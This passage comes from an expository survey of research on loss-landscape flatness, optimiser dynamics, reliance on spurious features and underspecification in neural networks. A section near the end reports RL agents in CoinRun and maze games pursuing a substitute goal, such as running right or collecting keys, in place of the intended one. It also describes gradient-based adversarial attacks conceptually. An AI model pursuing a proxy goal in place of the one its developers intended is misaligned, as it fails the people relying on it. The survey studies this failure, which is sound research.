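*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes two arguments for flatness. One is that a flat minimum has a short description. Moving the weights a distance d along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λd². If λ is 100 times smaller, d can be ten times larger for the same rise, so we can store the weight with one fewer decimal digit. A model that needs fewer digits is simpler in this sense, and simple models tend to generalise well.

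The other argument is that the decision boundary at a flat minimum probably keeps some distance from the training examples, because small changes in the weights move the boundary without raising the training loss much. The distance from an example to the boundary is its robust radius, which links flatness to robustness.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that the largest eigenvalue can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Take the earlier two-weight network, with weights a and b and loss (ab − 1)². At any solution ab = 1, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue,

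λ = 2(a² + b²)

The sharpness is 4 at (1, 1), about 200 at (10, 0.1) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.01), and there is no upper limit. All three networks return their input unchanged, so they do equally well on every input. The same trick works in ReLU networks, where we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's by it.

The difference in sharpness reflects a real difference in how much the loss rises when a weight changes. Adding 0.01 to b raises the loss to 0.0001 at (1, 1) and to 0.01 at (10, 0.1). But this difference depends on adding the same amount to b whether b is 1 or 0.1. If we instead raise both weights by 1%, the product becomes 1.0201 at either point and the loss rises equally.

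Scale-adjusted measures build on this. Adaptive sharpness scales the change to each weight by that weight's size, and here it has the same value at every solution. Relative sharpness is the squared length of one layer's weights times the trace of that layer's Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). For the layer with weight b, this is b² × 2a², which equals 2 at both points.

These measures answer the objection of Dinh and colleagues, but they still do not correlate reliably with performance. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested them in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, summarise that study as finding that sharpness often reflected the training settings more than the quality of the solution, and that it may not predict performance under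 distribution shift. Fan and colleagues also cite the 2023 study as evidence that flatter networks sometimes generalise worse.

### The edge of stability

One training setting that affects sharpness directly is the learning rate. Near a minimum, the gradient along a direction with curvature λ is λd, where d is the distance from the minimum. A step of gradient descent therefore multiplies d by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

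λ < 2/η

With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 200. Zhou, Sun and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for optimisers that rescale the gradient, with the curvature rescaled in the same way, in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026).

The two-weight network shows what happens above the limit. With η = 0.0105, the limit is about 190, so the solution (10, 0.1) is slightly too sharp. A run that starts next to it overshoots at every step, and the error ab − 1 changes sign and grows by about 10% each time. Meanwhile, each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly

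1 − 4η²(ab − 1)²

As long as the error is not zero, this factor is below 1, so the two weights become more equal and the sharpness falls. Once the sharpness drops below the limit, the oscillation dies down and the run settles at a solution with a sharpness of about 180.

In real networks, sharpness often rises during training until it reaches this limit and then stays near it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) called this the edge of stability. It complicates comparisons between flat and sharp solutions, because a run with a larger learning rate must end somewhere flatter. If that run also does better on new data, the learning rate may have caused both.

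### What stochastic gradient descent seeks

The limit of 2/η rules out very sharp solutions, but many others remain. According to Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, stochastic gradient descent has no preference for flatness as such. With a small learning rate, it behaves as if it were minimising

L(w) + (η/4) × (average squared length of the mini-batch gradients)

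It therefore drifts towards the lowest-loss solutions where individual mini-batches have the smallest gradients. Xu and colleagues call the second quantity gradient fluctuation.

In the two-weight network, fluctuation is proportional to sharpness. Suppose the targets are noisy, so that an example's target is 1 + e. At a solution with ab = 1, the squared length of that example's gradient is 4e²(a² + b²), which is 2e² times the sharpness. Reducing the fluctuation therefore means moving towards (1, 1), the flattest solution.

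With several outputs, fluctuation and sharpness can diverge, because fluctuation gives more weight to outputs with noisier targets, while sharpness weights all outputs equally. Xu and colleagues solved this case exactly for deep linear networks, measuring sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Training selects the flattest solution if the noise is equal in all outputs, but a sharper one if the noise is unequal, no matter how flat the starting point is. With two layers and two outputs, where the noise in one output is ten times as large as in the other, their formula gives a solution about 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest. This ratio grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal.

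Switching a run from mini-batches to the whole dataset stopped the sharpening, which supports the explanation. Unequal label noise also led to sharper solutions in small non-linear networks, including transformers. However, the theory applies only when the network cannot fit the targets exactly. If it fits them exactly, the gradient of the squared-error loss is zero for every example, so there is no fluctuation to reduce. The theory also assumes a small learning rate and does not explain the edge of stability.

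### Curvature during language-model pretraining

Zhou and colleagues tracked curvature during the training of language models with 93 million and 170 million weights. Sharpness jumped after the first update and then fell steeply, whereas researchers had seen it rise in smaller networks. This helps explain why developers start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually. When Zhou and colleagues raised the rate to its full value within 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, as we would expect if the rate exceeded 2/λ while λ was still high.

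Batch size mattered more later in training. After 20,480 steps, the models trained with small batches were in wider basins, but those trained with large batches had lower loss on held-out text. The comparison is uneven because the model trained with the largest batches had read about 160 billion tokens by then, while the model trained with the smallest had read about 10 billion.

Zhou and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula from statistical physics. If training could run long enough to move freely between minima, it would favour the one with the lowest value of

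F = L + (τ/2) ln det H

Here det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and τ is a noise level proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 higher than another but half the curvature in each of 100 directions. Its ln det H is lower by 100 ln 2, or about 69, so training favours this flatter minimum when τ is above about 0.0003 and the deeper, sharper one when τ is lower.

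The formula predicts that cutting the learning rate and enlarging the batch should have the same effect. In the experiments, dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and changing each by a factor of four gave nearly identical loss curves. These results are stronger evidence for the prediction than the derivation is, because the derivation assumes an infinitely small learning rate and a particular form of noise. For language models in this regime, a wide basin can simply mean that noise is keeping the loss higher than necessary.

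### More data, sharper minima

Fan and colleagues directly tested whether the flattest solution is the best one. They trained networks on subsets of an image dataset and measured all of them on the smallest subset, which every network fitted. They estimated the volume of each basin with Huang and colleagues' method, using 500 random directions scaled to the size of the weights in each layer.

In the loss landscape of a 60-image subset of MNIST, the network trained on only those images had a much larger basin than the network trained on the full dataset, but it was much less accurate on new images. A fully connected network classified 67.5% of test images correctly after training on 60 images and 97.7% after training on all 60,000. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network reached 23.0% with 50 images and 75.5% with 50,000. The good solutions also existed in the small dataset's landscape, but they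 were sharp, and training on the small dataset never reached them.

Adding data eliminates the flat, poor solutions because each new example restricts the weights further and shrinks the basins. For the fully connected MNIST network, the largest distance to the edge of the basin fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.18, so a thousandfold increase in data cut it to about 28% of its original value. Basins shrank even more when Fan and colleagues added examples with wrong labels, so most sharp solutions are probably bad, even though the best ones are sharp too.

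The link between flatness and accuracy depends on what the experimenter varies. When Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the batch size, small batches produced larger basins and better accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had reported. The relation reversed in modular arithmetic, even on fixed data, where the basin shrank steadily during grokking while accuracy on new questions rose from poor to good. These results concern accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The volume estimates also have the same weakness as those by Huang and colleagues.

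### Sharper minima under regularisation

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, varied the training method and kept the underlying dataset the same. They trained ten networks with each method, using the same ten sets of starting weights and data orders for every method. The table gives averages for an 18-layer residual network. Augmentation means random rotations and crops of the training images, and weight decay is a penalty on the length of the weight vector. The corrupted images have noise, compression or altered contrast. Calibration error measures how far the network's confidence departs from its accuracy.

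| Data and training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.186 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.174 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 0.077 | 2,903 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 53.0% | 38.8% | 0.220 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100, weight decay | 52.1% | 37.9% | 0.099 | 137 |
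| CIFAR-100, augmentation | 69.7% | 44.6% | 0.185 | 2,767 |

Augmentation made the networks more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, and about 85 times as sharp. Even sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima, usually ended at sharper minima than plain training. Sharpness did not cause the improvement, since weight decay also made the networks sharper and their accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. On a third dataset, TinyImageNet, some methods improved accuracy without increasing sharpness.

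Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how tightly the learned function is constrained. They trained small networks to separate two concentric rings of points, and moved the rings closer together. Sharpness rose, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. Memorising random labels raised it much further. In both cases the boundary has to pass close to the training points. Moving the rings together also lowers the largest robust radius any classifier could have. Sharpness therefore goes with fragility here, but the data cause both, and no flatter solution would help.

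### Changed weights and changed inputs

Flatness is by definition robustness to changes in the weights. This is useful, for example, when developers round the weights to save memory or train a network further. A related idea is the "safety basin" of a chatbot, a region of weight space where the model keeps refusing harmful requests. But users and attackers usually change a model's inputs, not its weights.

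A solution can be robust to changes in the inputs without being robust to changes in the weights, and vice versa. The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) respond identically to every input but very differently to a fixed change in the weights. In the cow example, the Hessian was the same at every solution, yet some solutions failed when the grass changed and others did not. Adjusting for scale does not solve this second problem, because curvature measured on the training data cannot show which feature will still predict the label in other data.

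Flatness is still connected to robustness for small changes to the input. In a linear model, changing an input x by 10% has the same effect as changing the weight by 10%, because w(x + 0.1x) = (w + 0.1w)x. The loss is therefore equally sensitive to both changes. Walter and colleagues extended this argument to deep networks.

### From a flat loss to a guaranteed radius

They split the network into two parts. The first part, φ, turns the input x into a list of m features. The last layer multiplies these by a weight matrix w to give a score for each of k classes, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p₁ to pₖ. With cross-entropy loss, the relative sharpness of the last layer on one example is

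κ = ‖w‖² × ‖φ(x)‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The last factor measures the network's uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.5 when both have probability 0.5, and about 0.002 when one has probability 0.999.

Walter and colleagues count a network as robust at an example if no input change up to length δ raises the loss by more than a chosen amount ε. Their argument has four steps:

1. Assume that φ changes by at most L times the change in the input. An input change of length δ then moves the features by at most Lδ.
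2. Assume that the feature vector has length at least r. The change in the features is then a rotated copy of the feature vector, multiplied by a number Δ that is at most Lδ/r.
3. The last layer is linear before the softmax, so changing its input in this way has the same effect as changing its weights by Δ times a rotated copy of w.
4. Expand the loss in powers of Δ. At a minimum the first-order term is zero. The second-order term is at most Δ²κ/2, and a bound on the third derivatives limits the rest.

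For inputs of length at most 1, the loss therefore rises by at most

δ²L²κ / (2r²) + δ³kmL⁶ / (24r³)

Lower sharpness reduces the first term, which improves the guarantee. Where that term dominates, the guaranteed radius scales as 1/√κ. Walter and colleagues give a cube root instead, but this seems to come from a slip in solving the cubic equation. The second term does not contain κ. If L = 10, r = 10, k = 10 and m = 512, then even with κ = 0 the bound allows a loss increase of 0.1 once the input changes by about 0.008. Walter and colleagues say they did not intend the bound as a tight guarantee, and real networks may tolerate larger changes.

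The condition in step 4 is also hard to meet. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients for individual examples average to zero, but each can be nonzero. There is also no reason for the gradient on a new image to be zero. Strictly, the bound covers only examples that the network already fits almost perfectly.

### Flat regions around wrong answers

Walter and colleagues then tested the connection by changing flatness without changing the predicted classes. After training, they multiplied the last layer's weights by a number s. This multiplies every class score by s, so the ranking of the classes, the decision boundary and the robust radius stay the same, but the network becomes more confident. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points in a two-class problem, which gives it a probability of 0.88. With s = 5, the lead is 10 and the probability is above 0.9999. κ falls to about a ninetieth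 of its old value, even though ‖w‖² is 25 times as large.

They tried values of s from 0.25 to 50 on several image classifiers, using a weak attack that changed the image in 25 tiny steps. The loss rose steadily over these steps when s was small, but when s was large it stayed almost constant before rising sharply. Within a single CIFAR-10 network, the loss also stayed low for longer around images with lower sharpness, as the theory predicts. The correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100, and even on CIFAR-10 the flat regions were too small to prevent misclassification.

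A stronger attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, took images beyond these regions. Sharpness rose and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept climbing. This follows from the formula for κ, because the network's uncertainty is greatest at the decision boundary, and once the image is well past it, the network is confident again, but in the wrong class. Walter and colleagues call these flat regions the "Uncanny Valley". Flatness there indicates confidence, whether or not the answer is correct.

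The formula may also account for part of the pattern that Mason-Williams and colleagues found. Plain training produced overconfident networks, as their calibration errors show, and overconfidence on the training images lowers κ. Augmentation makes the training images harder to fit with near certainty, so it could raise measured sharpness without changing how tightly the boundary surrounds the data.

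Confidence can even make a network appear robust when it is not. When Walter and colleagues attacked networks with s between 1 and 100, measured robust accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, about the same as accuracy on clean images. The attack failed because it follows the gradient of the loss, which almost vanishes in a very confident network. Adversarial images made against the original network still fooled the rescaled ones every time, so the weaknesses remained. Any study that relates flatness to robustness through gradient-based attacks needs to rule out this effect, known as gradient masking.

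Some earlier studies found robust networks in flatter regions of weight space. But in Walter and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on adversarial examples tolerated input changes about 20 times as large as an ordinary network did, and the trace of its Hessian was no lower (about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network).

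## Controlled experiments with misleading features in the training data

A simple kind of experiment can show which features of the input a network relies on, whereas the curvature of the loss does not. Experimenters train a network on a dataset in which two features both predict the label, then break the link between one feature and the label in the test data. If accuracy falls to the level of guessing, the network depended on that feature, and if it stays the same, the network ignored it.

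### Slabs and joined images

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used this design to test for simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect others. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because its values are above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones. A "5-slab" feature needs four pieces, because its values fall into five separate bands that alternate between the classes. Either feature alone is enough to predict every label.

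One dataset had a single linear feature and 49 5-slab features. The researchers randomized a feature by replacing its value in each test example with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, then measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Randomizing the linear feature lowered this measure to 0.5, but randomizing all 49 slab features at once left it at 1. The networks could learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the linear feature was missing.

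The same pattern appeared in images. Each picture placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image classifiers learned to label these pictures perfectly. When the digits were shuffled among the test pictures, the classifiers' scores no longer distinguished the two classes, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

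This reliance on one feature also makes networks easy to attack. An adversary could fool the networks trained on the slab data by altering only the linear feature, whereas fooling a classifier that used all the features would require altering many of them. Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation that fooled a joined-image classifier on most pictures, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

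Networks may rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict better. In another dataset, noise limited the linear feature to 95% accuracy, while each of the 7-slab features still predicted every label. The networks scored about 95% on test data and about 50% once the linear feature was broken. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, which is more than the linear feature allows, so they must have memorised many of the examples that it misclassified, although any one of the slab features would have classified them all correctly. Training came close to a perfect fit, so it did not get stuck at high loss, but the solution it found was worse than one based on the slab features.

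The result held for several designs and optimisers, and Shah and colleagues also proved a version of it for the early steps of training in a network with one hidden layer. The strength of the bias may still depend on the optimiser. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the bias was weaker with Adam than with plain gradient descent.

### How an easy feature starves a harder one

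One explanation for this neglect is that examples pull less on the weights as their margins grow, as in the maximum-margin proofs. With the logistic loss, the strength of the pull at margin m is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at 2 and about 0.007 at 5. An example that the network already classifies confidently using the easy feature therefore contributes very little to learning anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for features that differ in how often they appear.

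A linear model with two weights shows the size of the effect. During training, both features always agree with the label, but the easy one has size 3 and the hard one size 1, so the margin is m = 3w₁ + w₂. Each step of gradient descent adds 3η/(1 + e^m) to w₁ and η/(1 + e^m) to w₂. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the margin reaches about 6.9 after 1,000 steps, and the hard feature contributes only 0.7 of it. Had the model trained on the hard feature alone, that feature would have contributed 4.6. If the easy feature reverses after training, the margin becomes 0.7 − 6.2 = −5.5, and the model confidently predicts the wrong label.

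If the easy feature had size 1 instead of 3, the hard feature would have contributed 2.6. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks, under a linear approximation, when two features of unequal strength interact during training.

It also gives an example with points in two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. After a slight shift of the data allowed a straight line to separate them by a small margin, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that passed close to many points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

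If shrinking gradients cause the neglect, then keeping the network's outputs small should reduce it. *Gradient Starvation* tests this by adding a penalty on the squared outputs. The data are coloured MNIST digits, which the network must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned colour, but colour gave less confident predictions, so shape could outweigh it.

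This result supports the mechanism, with two reservations. The experimenters tuned the penalty on the test environment, which developers normally can't do. Colour was also the better predictor in the training data, so the objective itself favoured it, and the penalty cut training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. The penalty would not help in the two-weight example, because both features appear in fixed proportion in every example and every gradient still points in the same direction.

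### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Shah and colleagues planted features that a person could recognise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs already contain features that people would not notice. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small, deliberate change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. For example, a faint pattern of pixels might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. The pattern would help a classifier, but an adversary could add it to a photograph of a dog without anyone noticing.

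To test whether such features exist, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a different class, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

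The new network did far better than guessing on the original test images. It would have learned nothing useful about real cats if the adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, including results for a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
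| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog is labeled "cat", the visible shape of a dog predicts "cat" perfectly in training but gives the wrong answer in the test, so a network that used only visible shapes would get almost every test image wrong. With random classes, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features, because the changes may slightly strengthen those of the new class. This cannot explain the accuracy in the last row, because the visible features there predict the wrong class in the test.

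Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They began with a network made robust by training on adversarial examples. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the robust network represented it in nearly the same way as the original. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to adjust the images, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

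The same kind of training can therefore produce a fragile or a fairly robust network, depending on the data. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the fragility does not come from a particular training method. The objective would be the cause if fragile features added accuracy that robust ones can't, but the experiment doesn't establish this for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard losses lead to an accurate and fragile one, which is a failure of selection like those in the proofs about clusters.

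Some adversarial examples do not come from useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that contain no such features, so a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the relabelling experiment and calls examples without useful features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

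A model trained on few examples can also become fragile by picking up their uninformative parts. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses linear regression with one strong informative direction and many weak uninformative ones. Suppose the informative direction has variance 1,000 and each of 50,000 uninformative directions has variance 1. One gradient step of the best size, on a single example, cuts the test error to about 5% of the error of a model that always outputs zero. But the step also copies that example's uninformative values into the weights. By the paper's formulas, an adversary who changes a new input by about 2% of its length, in the direction of those copied values, can shift the output by one standard deviation of the label. More training examples reduce this sensitivity.

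### Features that networks learn but do not use

A network that ignores a feature in its answers may still have learned to detect it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) investigated this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the standard version, 95% of the training pictures show a bird on its usual background. They measured worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst.

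When every training picture showed a bird against its usual background, the network's worst-group accuracy was only 38.4%. The same network reached 94% on test pictures with plain grey backgrounds, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. It could therefore recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to correct the weighting, which happens in the last layer. They discarded this layer, kept the rest of the network fixed, and fitted a new last layer on a small set of examples in which all groups were equally common. The table shows the effect on four benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to predict hair colour, which correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, which correlates with words such as "never". In CivilComments, it is to decide whether a comment is toxic, which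 correlates with mentions of groups of people.

| Benchmark | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Average: before | Average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group results were close to those of methods that train the whole network with a group objective. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell on every benchmark. The misleading feature helps on data with the same mix of groups as the training set, so part of the problem is the objective.

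All four benchmarks used pretrained networks, which may have learned the relevant features before training on the misleading data. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the simple half perfectly predicted the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, as expected from the earlier work. A new last layer could still classify images by the harder half when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It was unreliable only when the harder half was a CIFAR-10 photograph. When the simple half did not match the label in 1% of training images, the new layer could classify the photographs too, with nearly the best possible accuracy.

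The gradient of the logistic loss may explain why a few exceptions matter so much. An image on which the easy feature gives the wrong answer has a negative margin. At a margin of −5, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.993, about 150 times its magnitude at a margin of 5, so such an image has far more influence on the weight updates. Data with a perfect correlation contain no such images, so the extreme neglect that Shah and colleagues found may be much rarer in real data, where most correlations have exceptions.

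Retraining the last layer has limits because a network can discard a needed feature before that layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They fitted a classifier to features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

An experiment on texture by Kirichenko and colleagues also suggests that the earlier layers matter. When shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ImageNet network classified 21.4% of images by shape. Retraining the last layer on pictures with the original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also requires balanced examples, so someone must already know or suspect which feature is misleading.

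### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

The same ambiguity can affect what a system trained by reinforcement learning aims for. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents perform well on levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. Because the coin is always there, an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that runs right.

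In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. In this case of goal misgeneralisation, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting collected coins doesn't show whether an agent is seeking the coin, because an agent running right often hits it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

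More varied training levels largely solved the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it, and that a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. A small difference in reward corrected the agents. If running right finds a moved coin about half the time, an agent that ignores the coin loses only about 1% of the reward when the coin is moved in 2% of levels.

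Such a small difference is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

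A third task rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

Even the parts of one agent can learn different substitutes for the goal. The CoinRun agents had a policy, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward to guide the policy's training. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, and gave its highest estimates next to it whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, because the policy had learned to move right.

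These agents were small networks playing simple games, so their preferences for position and colour may not carry over to large pretrained models. Although the reward was consistent with more than one goal, agents trained from different seeds learned the same substitute goal, so comparing repeated runs on these levels would not have revealed the ambiguity.

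## Repeated training runs: equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

The CoinRun agents all ran past the coin, whatever their starting seed. In many other tasks, repeated runs reach nearly the same test score but behave differently on other inputs, which is direct evidence of underspecification. Researchers can make this comparison even with networks too large for the sampling experiments.

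### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and the runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

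McCoy and colleagues then chose sentence pairs on which a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains every word of the second. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

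Passive sentences produced a different pattern. On pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", no copy got more than 4% of the answers right. The same training data therefore allowed the runs to differ in one respect but led them all to the same mistake in another.

McCoy and colleagues attributed the variation to many local minima that attract training equally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that gives this some support, which found that the copies that used the shortcut and those that did not lay in separate low-loss regions. But the two groups scored almost equally well, so training was not stuck at high loss.

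### Why the data can leave the answer open

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with an epidemic forecast. Their model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

In an SIR epidemic model with transmission rate β per day and an infectious period of D days, early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. For example, β = 0.7 with D = 2 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so both fit the early data. But the model predicts that the first epidemic will peak with about 4.5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%. The starting value of D determines which forecast gradient descent returns.

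To test for the same problem in large networks, researchers trained each one many times, confirmed that the copies had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test, and then compared them on harder tests. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on pixelated images.

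The choice of seed accounted for little of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points, while networks typically differed from each other by a few points. Some of the shared drop was unavoidable because pixelation destroys information, but the rest could come from the objective or from a bias common to every run.

The random seed can also affect how strongly a model relies on a stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured whether each model rated sentences about a profession as closer to sentences about women or about men. The correlation between this measure and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

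### Real differences and test noise

Two networks can score differently on a test by luck, because any test contains a limited number of questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated this luck from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions, so the runs were more alike than their test scores suggested. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation between its runs was real.

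In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of clearly read English. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the recordings and dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network. On new recordings from the same source, the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, differed by at most 0.04 points between runs. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by up to 8.57 points, which noise cannot explain.

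The run with the lowest error on the familiar kind of recording had the highest error on Common Voice, so a developer choosing by the ordinary score would have picked the worst run for this use. Three runs of a model with a decoder four times as large showed a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.06 points against 2.66. Ginjala and colleagues compared accents on 2,333 recordings and then on a larger set of 8,998. The margin of error due to sampling shrank ninefold, but the differences between runs hardly changed.

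Adding 500 hours of more varied speech to the training data reduced the seed's effect on most measures of unequal accuracy between groups of speakers. Training for three passes over the original 460 hours increased that effect. This suggests the extra variety helped, not just the longer training, though Ginjala and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### Runs with different robust radii

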